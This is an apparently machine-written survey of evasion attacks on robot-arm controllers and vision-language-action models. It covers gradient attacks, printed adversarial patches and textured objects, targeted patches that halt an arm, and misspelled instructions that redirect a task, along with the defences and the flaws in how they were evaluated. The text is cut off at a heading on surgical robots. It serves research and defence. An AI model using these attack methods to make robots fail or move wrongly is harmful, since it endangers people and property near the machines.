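# Evasion attacks on learned robot controllers, and three defences: bounded perturbations, online weight readjustment and weight protection

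## Learned robot controllers and how evasion attacks work

Many robots use a neural network that takes in camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction, and outputs the next movement. Developers train the network on recorded demonstrations, or by trial and error with rewards for success. An evasion attack changes the network's inputs to make the robot act wrongly, without changing the network itself. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, where the harm is a wrong label, but on a robot the harm can be a collision or a dropped object.

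### The policy and its loop

A robot's policy, or learned controller, is the learned function that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) distinguish the state, the actual condition of the surroundings, from the observation, the sensors' data about it. The two can differ even without an attacker, because sensors have errors. An evasion attacker can exploit the policy's reliance on the observation alone.

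A robot runs its policy in a closed loop: each action changes the scene, and the next observation comes from the changed scene. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write this loop as a long chain with separate steps for the robot's estimate of the world, its reasoning and its plan. A short version is enough for evasion:

$$o_t \to a_t \to x_{t+1} \to o_{t+1}$$

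Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $x_{t+1}$ is the resulting physical scene. Liu and colleagues point out that a small error at one step can alter the next observation and grow over a long task. But the loop can also repair errors. Suppose an altered image sends a gripper one centimetre too far to the left. The next unaltered image shows the cup one centimetre further to the right, and the policy may correct the error. So an attacker who alters one image has a harder job than one who alters every image, and a large change in a single output doesn't necessarily make the task fail. The success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, is a better measure of an attack's effect.

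### How a VLA produces movements

Many recent policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot movements. A VLA commonly outputs a short run of movements at once, called an action chunk, and there are three main ways to produce it.

In direct regression, the network computes all the numbers in the chunk in a single pass. Developers train it to produce numbers close to a human demonstrator's. *Physical AI* (2026) describes OpenVLA-OFT as trained with the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. Each input gives only one chunk, so a model of this type cannot represent two equally good options, such as going left or right round an obstacle.

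A VLA with discrete tokens represents a movement as a sequence of symbols $q_1, q_2, \dots$ from a fixed list. It predicts each symbol from the ones before it and the context $c$, with probability $p(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)$. The simplest scheme divides the range of each movement dimension into bins, giving one symbol per dimension per time step. Newer schemes such as FAST first compress the whole action chunk, according to *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

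Flow matching turns random noise into a movement in small steps. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated chunk $a$ with noise $z$, so that $a_t = t z + (1-t)a$, and the network learns the direction $z - a$. In use, the robot's software follows that direction backwards from $t=1$ (pure noise) to $t=0$ (a clean movement). Early VLAs used tokens, and more recent ones use flow matching or the related diffusion method (*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation*, 2026).

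The attacker's target depends on the controller's output type. With regression, the attacker can shift the output numbers directly. With tokens, the attacker raises the probability of a wrong symbol, which then becomes part of the context for the symbols that follow. Flow matching is more awkward to attack, since the starting noise is random and the attacker has to influence the output through several refinement steps. A result for one output type therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for the others without a test.

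### The LIBERO benchmark

VLA papers often report success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm. Three ten-task suites each vary one thing: where the objects are (Spatial), which object the robot must move (Object) or what it must achieve (Goal). The other 100 tasks mix these, and ten long ones among them form a fourth suite (LIBERO-Long). The simulator checks a list of conditions to determine whether the robot succeeded. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside. VLA developers use the four ten-task suites, for example in *Libra-VLA* (2026).

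Scores on the standard tasks are now close to 100%. One model in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed 96.75% of them. The same model, without further training, completed 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 variants with changed cameras, lighting, layouts and wording. Its success rate was 94.92% with changed lighting but only 65.67% with changed camera viewpoints. Each variant got a single trial and the categories differ in difficulty, so the ranking is approximate. Changes to the robot's hardware and set-up lower success by comparable amounts. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies factors such as camera mounting, calibration and table height, and the pooled success of nine recent VLAs fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle severity and to 50.9% at the highest.

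No attacker chose any of those changes. An attack that cuts a VLA's success rate from 95% to 60% does about as much damage as a badly mounted camera, so experimenters need a control with random or ordinary changes of the same size before they can conclude much about attacks from the result.

### What counts as evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a trained model's inputs to make it act wrongly, without interfering with its training. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) contrasts evasion with poisoning, where the attacker plants malicious examples in the training data. A backdoor is a variant of poisoning in which the attacker hides a trigger in the model during training and sets it off later with a specially made input.

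Backdoors are easy to confuse with evasion because both can end with a strange object in front of the camera. A sticker on a mug is evasion if the attacker computed its pattern against a model that its developers had trained honestly. It is a backdoor if someone added pictures of the sticker to the training data so that the model learned to react to it, and the remedy then lies in the data. Liu and colleagues' survey of embodied agents classifies an attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses, whatever the final damage looks like. By that rule, corrupting the stored network weights, for instance through a bit flip (a change of one stored binary digit), is a third kind of attack, because the inputs are genuine but the model is no longer the one its developer released.

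### What the attacker knows and can touch

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute how each input number affects the output, while a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a black-box attacker that sees only the state given to a game-playing policy and the policy's action probabilities.

"Black-box" also has a looser use. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) apply it to an attacker who has no access to the target's weights but can train their own policy on the same game. The attacker computes a perturbation against that policy and applies it to the target, relying on the tendency of such perturbations to transfer between models that do the same task. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the attacker knew the target's architecture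 and training method and lacked only its random starting weights. In the second, the attacker did not know the training method either. The less the attacker knew, the weaker the attacks were, but for most games even the second version cut scores significantly, especially with larger perturbations.

Wang and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their review because they are less feasible against real cyber-physical systems. That is reasonable for a factory controller whose weights never leave the plant, but much less so for a robot running a published VLA, since anyone can download the model and compute gradients. Defenders also learn more from white-box tests, because the weights may not stay secret. An attack is adaptive, though, only if it is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat, so an experiment can give the attacker the weights and still not be adaptive.

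Attackers also differ in which inputs they can change. An attacker outside the robot can change the scene, for instance with an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that misleads a vision network. An attacker with access to the robot's software can change every pixel between the camera and the network. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists one attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Joint readings, position estimates and the written instruction are inputs too. Wang and colleagues add that a false reading has to be plausible, a constraint that laboratory attacks tend to ignore. A falsified chemical tank level must stay below the highest level the sensor can report, and a false joint angle must likewise be one that the joint can reach.

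### Norm bounds

If an attacker could replace the whole image, the problem would be trivial, since no policy can act well on a picture of something else. Researchers therefore study bounded perturbations, input changes whose size stays within a fixed limit, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. To measure the size of a change $\delta$ with components $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ they use a norm, usually one of these:

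$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, each by at most $\varepsilon$. An L1 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. To compare the norms fairly, Huang and colleagues gave each attacker the budget that a uniform change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel would use, which for $n$ pixels is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for L2 and $\varepsilon n$ for L1. The L1 attacker did the most damage. In Pong, its best attack was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

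The norm is a rough measure of whether a person would notice a perturbation. Shifting a camera a few centimetres changes many pixels by far more than a typical budget, yet the new picture still looks normal. Viewpoint changes are among the changes that degrade VLA performance most, so a policy that withstands every perturbation within an L∞ bound may still fail after a small camera shift.

### The gradient attacks

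Training uses a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows with the distance between the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ and the desired output $y$. Developers lower the loss by changing $\theta$. An attacker raises it by changing $x$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input number, how fast the loss rises when that number rises, so under an L∞ bound the obvious move is to push every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

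$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It needs one gradient computation. It's also only as good as the assumption that the loss keeps rising in a straight line over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient at each:

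$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside $x+S$ to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ bound, the projection clips each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points around the same image. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, so they conjecture that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so for robots it supports little more than using PGD as the standard test.

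Unlike with a classifier, nobody supplies the correct answer $y$ for each moment of a policy's operation. Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy is good at its task and used its preferred action as $y$. For policies that always pick the highest-scoring action, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the team had to convert the scores to probabilities before they could attack.

The one-step method often cut a policy's game score by half or more with an L∞ budget of 0.001 (on pixel values from 0 to 1). But an 8-bit image stores values in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so rounding to 8 bits erases a perturbation this small. The attacker must therefore change the network's input after the camera has produced the image, which is a strong assumption for a robot.

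### Why a small change can move an output so far

A linear example shows where the power of these attacks comes from. Take a policy that outputs a single number, the sum of $n$ inputs that each have the same weight $w$. An attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The worst change moves every input the same way and shifts the action by

$$n \cdot w \cdot \varepsilon$$

Random changes of the same size, plus or minus $\varepsilon$ with equal chance, mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and the typical shift is about $\sqrt{n} \cdot w \cdot \varepsilon$. The attacker's chosen change has an effect about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ input numbers, that is about 388 times.

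Suppose the output is a gripper displacement in metres, with $w = 0.0001$ and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, which is one step of an 8-bit image. The random change moves the gripper by about 0.15 millimetres, while the chosen one moves it by 5.9 centimetres, enough to miss a cup. With equal weights, the worst change is a uniform brightening, which an engineer could perhaps correct for. If half the weights are negative, the displacements are the same, but the worst change looks like faint static.

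*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the same square-root relationship for linear classifiers, where random noise must be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as the worst-case change to flip a decision. It also considers an attacker with partial control, who needs a perturbation only about ten times the worst-case size when confined to a random 1% of the possible directions.

Real networks are not linear, so how closely they follow the linear example has to be measured. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) did this in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, using the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid research robot. They changed each image by the same L2 distance, once at random and once adversarially, and recorded how far the network's internal description of the image moved. The random changes moved it by 0.022 on average and the adversarial ones by 2.386, about 108 times as far.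 For images with 49,152 input numbers, the linear rule predicts a ratio of about 222. The comparison is rough because the iCub network outputs 4,096 numbers and not one, but the adversarial changes had a much larger effect than the random ones, as the example predicts.

Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. The networks it tested bent more often along the direction of the one-step attack than along random directions, and the original and attacked images did not lie on the same linear piece. So the example explains why the number of inputs matters so much, but not how large the effect is in a trained network. The bends are also a reason to prefer PGD's many steps to a single long one.

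### Attacks on a policy in a loop

PGD finds a bad input for one moment, and a robot's task has many. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, to cover this. The standard model has states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $R$, probabilities $p$ for what happens next and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues add an attacker $\nu$ who replaces the observed state with a false one from an allowed set $B(s)$:

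$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ acts on the false state and the world moves on from the true one. For a fixed policy, the expected reward under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

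At each state, the attacker picks the false state $\hat s$ that minimizes the sum of the immediate and future rewards. The attacker may cause an error that looks harmless now because it leads to a bad state ten steps later. An attack on single images cannot plan ahead in this way.

Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward once the attacker swaps the states, while a policy that acts at random still gets some. They prove that a policy that randomises its actions can beat every policy that doesn't, which never happens in the standard model. They also prove that in some cases no policy is best in every state, so a defender has to decide which states matter more.

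They also show that the loss from the strongest attacker is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change that an allowed false state can cause in the policy's action probabilities (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), where $\alpha = 2\,[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\max|R|$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward. No attacker can reduce a policy's total discounted reward by more than 200 times the largest reward at that $\gamma$, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.01. It supports the advice to keep a policy's actions stable under small input changes, but it is too loose to guarantee much. The analysis also assumes that the attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, which excludes an attacker who watches the robot and adapts.

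### Three defences, and two terms with double meanings

The first defence covers perturbations within a set bound. Developers train the policy on the worst ones they can find (adversarial training), or prove that no perturbation within the bound can change the output by more than a stated amount (a certificate). The second defence is online readjustment, in which the defender changes the weights while the robot is operating to counter conditions or attacks that training did not cover. The third, weight protection, keeps the stored weights identical to those the developer released. It addresses corrupted memory or files, not evasion.

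"Bounded perturbation" refers both to the limit on what an attacker may do and to the set of perturbations that a defender trains or proves robustness against. Mądry and colleagues use the same $S$ for both, which simplifies the mathematics. In practice, an attacker need not stay within the defender's set, so a policy trained against an L∞ budget of 0.01 has no assured robustness to a budget of 0.02 or to a different kind of attack, such as a sticker.

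"Online weight readjustment" can mean two different operations. The defender may change the network weights, which are the numbers inside one network, and this can produce behaviour that nobody has tested. Or the defender may keep several finished policies unchanged and adjust the mixture weights, which are the probabilities of choosing each policy. The robot is then limited to policies trained beforehand.

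### History: the attacks of 2017

Attacks on learned policies at run time date from 2017. In February Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) followed in May with a study on Pong, and Melis and colleagues published their work on the iCub robot in August. The iCub's vision combined a fixed, pre-trained network with a small classifier, which the robot updated whenever a human teacher corrected it. Melis and colleagues added a rule that rejected images unlike any in the training set, and attackers then needed much larger perturbations. With large enough perturbations, however, the fixed network's representation of an attacked image became indistinguishable from that of a genuine image of another object, and retraining the small classifier could not fix this. The experiments measured recognition, not movement.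 The researchers also confined the changes to the label on a detergent package to simulate a sticker, but they did not make a real one.

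## Patches and objects placed in a robot arm's view

Since the simulated sticker of 2017, several groups have computed patterns that an attacker could print and leave near a robot arm, either as a flat patch or on the surface of an object. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's software during the attack, but usually needs some access to the model beforehand to compute the pattern.

### The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack

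Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The attack targets an early stage of the vision-language-action (VLA) model. The model's image encoder cuts the camera image into tiles and turns each tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A language encoder turns each word of the instruction into an embedding too. The rest of the VLA computes the movement from these embeddings.

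EDPA uses two losses, and the attacker looks for a patch that raises both. The alignment loss measures how far the patch breaks the match between image and text. Let $p_i$ be the embedding of tile $i$ in the clean image, $p_i'$ the embedding of the same tile once the patch is in the picture, and $w_j$ the embedding of word $j$. The loss is the average change in cosine similarity, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two embeddings point the same way:

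$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\big|$$

If the patch lowers the similarity between the tile that shows the bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.6 to 0.1, that pair adds 0.5 to the loss. A tile of bare table that becomes more similar to "bowl" adds to it too, because the loss includes changes in either direction.

The contrastive loss measures how far the patch pushes the image embeddings from their clean values. For each clean tile, it uses similarity to compute the probability of matching the tile to its own altered version among all the altered tiles. The loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability, so it rises as the matches become less certain. Xu and colleagues added it because some VLAs connect words and images only loosely, so breaking that connection may do little harm. Their test on π0, a VLA that uses flow matching, is consistent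 with this because its failure rate rose as they gave the contrastive loss more weight.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the arm because neither loss contains an action. Two earlier patch attacks on OpenVLA did need such knowledge. UADA pushes the model's action tokens as far as possible from the correct ones, so it depends on how that model encodes movements, and UPA shifts the three numbers that set the gripper's direction of travel. Both also require the weights of the whole model, while EDPA requires only those of the encoders. EDPA is still a white-box attack on part of the model, so calling it "model-agnostic" is a slight overstatement.

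Xu and colleagues tested EDPA in simulation on the four LIBERO suites, with 50 runs of each task and three random seeds. The patch covered about 5% of the image. The table gives failure rates (100% minus the success rate), first without a patch and then with EDPA.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 100% | 1.4% → 39.7% | 3.5% → 29.8% |
| Object | 12.0% → 100% | 2.0% → 52.3% | 2.3% → 39.5% |
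| Goal | 26.9% → 100% | 2.8% → 80.8% | 12.0% → 44.3% |
| Long | 48.1% → 100% | 4.9% → 86.4% | 40.8% → 70.7% |
| Average | 25.3% → 100% | 2.8% → 64.8% | 14.7% → 46.1% |

EDPA harmed all three models, although they produce movements in different ways (tokens, direct regression and flow matching). A patch of random noise also did some harm, raising the average failure rate to 46.7% for OpenVLA, 14.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 19.4% for π0. So about 21 of the 75 percentage points that EDPA added to OpenVLA's failure rate would have occurred with any odd-looking patch of that size.

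OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while the other two models also have a camera on the wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra view helps a model resist patches, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. Xu and colleagues put a separate patch into each camera's image because they couldn't compute how a single patch would look to both cameras. A real patch on the table would often be out of the wrist camera's view, so the two-camera results may overstate the effect of one printed patch.

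An attacker may not have the exact model that runs on the robot, so Xu and colleagues computed patches on the public base models and applied them to the versions that developers had fine-tuned for LIBERO. Average failure was 75.1% for OpenVLA, 29.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 23.9% for π0. These rates are about 28, 15 and 4 points higher than with the noise patch, so on π0 the transferred patch did hardly better than noise. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, also found that EDPA transferred poorly to π0, whose average success fell only from 92% to 81.5%. OpenVLA's average success fell to almost nothing in their tests too.

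### Why the patches look like robot arms

Every patch that Xu and colleagues examined, including the UADA and UPA patches, contained shapes resembling a robot arm. They suspect that the image encoders overfit to the appearance of arms. Robot training sets are small, and an arm takes up a large part of nearly every third-person image in them.

Wang, Xu and Li looked for this effect inside the encoder and found strong robot-like features at the position of a UADA patch. They then added a second robot arm, with its natural appearance, to the scene. OpenVLA's average success fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's fell from 92% to 45%, a far larger drop than EDPA caused on π0 in the same tests. This suggests that much of a patch's effect comes from confusing the policy about where its own arm is, and an attacker may not need a strange pattern to do that.

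### Xu and colleagues' defence

Their defence is a form of adversarial training, which a later section covers in general, and it retrains only the image encoder. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the one in training, $v$ a clean image and $v \oplus \delta$ the same image with patch $\delta$. The training minimises the average of

$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2$$

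with $\alpha = 0.5$. The left-hand term keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were. The right-hand term pulls the embeddings of patched images towards the clean ones. Since the target in both cases is the original encoder's output, the rest of the VLA can stay as it is. The training patches come from all stages of EDPA's optimisation, and the procedure regularly starts again from noise so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist one patch only.

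Xu and colleagues evaluated the defence on OpenVLA, the weakest of the three models. These are success rates averaged over the four suites:

| Scene | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random-noise patch | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| EDPA | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

The defence lowered success on clean scenes by about 1.5 points and almost removed the effect of the noise patch. Against EDPA, it recovered a little under half of the clean success rate. Success under EDPA with the defence varied widely between suites, at 60.6% on Spatial, 41.4% on Object, 26.1% on Goal and 8.8% on Long.

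The paper does not say whether the EDPA patch was rebuilt against the retrained encoder before testing. If the test reused the patch computed on the original encoder, an attacker with the new weights could probably push the success rate below 34.2%. In the paper's table, UADA, which the training did not use, left a success rate of only 21.7%, and an attacker who knows of the defence could choose UADA instead. The 34.2% is best read as an upper limit on the success rate that this defence secures.

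### Why a patch falls outside a small norm bound

L∞ bounds are poorly suited to defending against patches, which change few pixels but change them by a large amount. EDPA's patch replaces 2,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels, which is 7,500 of its 150,528 input numbers, and each may take any value. Suppose it changes each of those 7,500 numbers by 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), which is common in image research, would have to be 16 times larger to include this patch. Raising the budget $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 would include it, but would also let an attacker turn every pixel mid-grey, and no policy can act on a blank image.

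The result is similar under the L2 norm, where the patch measures $0.5 \times \sqrt{7500} \approx 43$ and a change of 8/255 to every number in the image measures about 12. Under the L1 norm, the patch measures 3,750 and the whole-image change about 4,700, so an L1 bound of about 4,700 would include the patch. It would also include many changes that no sticker can make, such as bright dots scattered over the whole scene.

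The previous section's linear policy has a weight of 0.0001 metres on each input number. The same patch moves that policy's gripper by $7500 \times 0.0001 \times 0.5 = 0.375$ metres, while changing every number by 1/255 moves it by 0.059 metres. Real networks are not linear, so this only illustrates the scale.

Patch researchers therefore limit the patch's area. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) allows any colours inside the patch and caps only its size. Defenders who want a certificate against patches also have to reason about area. According to Wang, Xu and Li, one such defence, CertVLA, masks parts of the image in turn and checks that the resulting actions agree. They object that it has to run the VLA many times for each decision.

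### Objects with adversarial surfaces

A flat patch looks different from the side, which matters when a camera moves with the arm. Some attackers therefore put the pattern on a solid object. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a white-box attack that computes a surface texture for an object to mislead a wrist-camera policy from any viewing angle. *Tex3D* (2026) also optimises textures on three-dimensional objects, and tests 3D-printed versions with a Franka arm.

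*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the attack with the fullest physical results, a universal adversarial object in the form of a patterned sphere with a radius of 3 centimetres. The attack is black-box and optimises the sphere's texture to make normally successful tasks fail, push the gripper off its usual path (especially late in the task) and change its direction of motion abruptly. A smaller term in the objective keeps the texture smooth so that it prints well. The task-failure term matters most, and removing it reduced the drop in one model's success rate from 32.3 to 18.6 percentage points.

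Yang and colleagues tested two policies, π0 and RDT, a diffusion-based VLA for two-armed robots. In their abstract, they report that the sphere reduced average success by 31.2%–39.9%. These figures are percentage points, and the relative falls are much larger. The simulation rows below are averages over the 13 tasks, recalculated from the individual results because the paper's printed averages differ from these by up to 2.4 points.

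| Setting | No sphere | With sphere | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation, tidy table | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, simulation, cluttered | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| π0, simulation, tidy table | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| π0, simulation, cluttered | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |
| RDT, real robot, 5 tasks | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| π0, real robot, 5 tasks | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

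The cluttered scenes also had varied lighting and materials. The robots' success rate there was already low without the attack, so the drop in percentage points looks ordinary, although the attack eliminated nearly all of their successes.

On the real robot, the sphere kept about 82% of the effect it had in simulation on the same tasks. One sentence in the paper wrongly presents that 82% as the fall in the success rate. The sphere worked best when all three cameras could see it. When only one camera could see it, the success rate fell by 14 to 19 points. The fall was larger when only the wrist cameras could see the sphere (16 to 21 points) than when only the overhead camera could (12 to 15).

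Yang and colleagues report no trials with a plain sphere. An unfamiliar ball in the workspace may distract a policy or get in its way, and in Xu and colleagues' tests even a square of noise reduced OpenVLA's performance by 21 points. The same test reduced π0's by only about 5, so the sphere's pattern probably accounts for most of the damage to π0, but these results don't show how much. The texture is "universal" in the sense that Yang and colleagues optimised a single one across both policies and many tasks. They report no test on a policy left out of the optimisation.

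### A patch computed from the first frames

Many patch attacks assume the attacker can compute the pattern from recordings of whole task runs. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to the first 10 to 40 frames of a run that may last several hundred. The patch then stays fixed for the rest of the run. The attacker can't change the model but can see its attention weights, which show which parts of the image matter for each word of the instruction.

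The attack puts the patch where the model's attention is strongest. It chooses the patch's content to draw the attention for words like "bowl" away from the bowl, and to make the arm turn sharply from the path it has been following. Wang, Han and colleagues call both effects proxies for failure.

With 30 frames, the attack made OpenVLA fail in 81.0% of simulated runs on average, compared with 55% to 59% for the earlier attacks UADA, UPA and TMA given the same frames. With 10 frames, the failure rate dropped to 58.7%. The attack was weakest on the Spatial suite, where the movements are short and the robot can often correct a small deviation before the task ends. Blurring the image or compressing it as a JPEG, two simple ways to weaken a fine pattern, lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points.

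These simulated figures are hard to compare with those for EDPA. The paper defines its measure as the share of runs that fail. UADA with 10 frames scores only 12.0% on the Long suite, but in Xu and colleagues' tests OpenVLA failed 48.1% of the time on that suite with no patch. The measure may count only runs that the robot would otherwise have completed.

### Trials on real arms

Wang, Han and colleagues also printed a patch 18 centimetres square and propped it up to face the camera above a real arm. They ran two tasks, each 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. The defence paper by Wang, Xu and Li reports a smaller trial in which a UPA patch was in view while an arm had to put a toy duck into a bowl. The table lists both alongside the sphere.

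| Trial | Policy | Runs per condition | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues, bottle into pot | OpenVLA | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, toy tiger between bowls | OpenVLA | 50 | 58% | 8% |
| Wang, Xu and Li, duck into bowl | OpenVLA | 20 | 95% | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues, five tasks | RDT | not given | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, five tasks | π0 | not given | 60.2% | 28.4% |

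The effects are too large to be chance in the trials that report their number of runs. None of these trials included a harmless control on the real robot, such as a printed photograph of the same size. Every flat-patch result in the table comes from OpenVLA, which was also the most fragile model in simulation.

Wang, Xu and Li's trial tested a defence that uses the robot's joint sensors. A patch can change the camera image but not the joint readings. The defence uses the joint angles, the arm's shape and the camera's known position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It compares this with where the encoder's features look most like a robot. If the two places are far apart, it raises an alarm and masks the tiles that cause the mismatch. With the defence on, the real robot completed 16 of 20 attacked runs, compared with 5 without it and 19 with no patch. In simulation, OpenVLA's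 average success under EDPA was 62%, close to the 68% it reached on clean scenes.

They also tested an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and changed the UADA objective to keep the mismatch small. The patches that avoided detection did about as little harm as noise. They concede that an attack on the policy's view of the objects could get past the check if it left the policy's view of the arm intact. The adaptive test is better evidence than Xu and colleagues give for their encoder, though it covers one attack on one LIBERO suite.

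### Can an attacker steer the arm?

EDPA, the sphere and the patch from the first frames are all untargeted, meaning the attacker wants the task to fail but doesn't choose how. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a targeted attack, which tries to make the robot take one action the attacker has chosen, such as standing still or moving forward. The researchers use an image-generating model to make the patch look like an ordinary picture. In their demonstration, a Franka arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when they placed the printed patch in view. The arm stopped, resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back.

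The attack success rate that Han and colleagues report reaches 100% in several simulated settings, but it counts every failed task, whatever the robot did, so it is weaker evidence of steering than it may appear. They also measure steering directly, as the share of steps on which the robot performs the attacker's chosen action, and report high values. OpenVLA already failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless picture in the patch's place. A version of the attack that sees only the policy's outputs also worked, but its default is about 205,000 queries per patch, more than an outsider could realistically send to someone else's robot.

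An attacker can also choose which object the robot mishandles. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) presents a reusable patch whose position determines that object, so the attacker does not need a new pattern for each one.

Making an arm carry out a different task from start to finish is harder than freezing it. To freeze the arm, a patch has to produce the same output at every step. To make the arm put a bowl in the wrong place, the attack has to leave reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing intact and change only the destination. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this by altering the written instruction. In their example, the misspelled instruction "put the bowl on the staove" leads the robot to put the bowl on the plate. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot reached the attacker's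 goal and failed the original task. The success rate exceeded 90% on seven of nine VLA designs.

The altered wording probably works because the policy has already learned to put a bowl on a plate, so the attacker only has to trigger the wrong learned task. A patch could in principle do the same through the image, but the patches tested here only stopped the arm, sent it in a fixed direction or made it fail its task. Unlike a sticker on the table, the text attack requires control over the instruction that the robot receives.

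## Small changes to the camera images of a surgical robot

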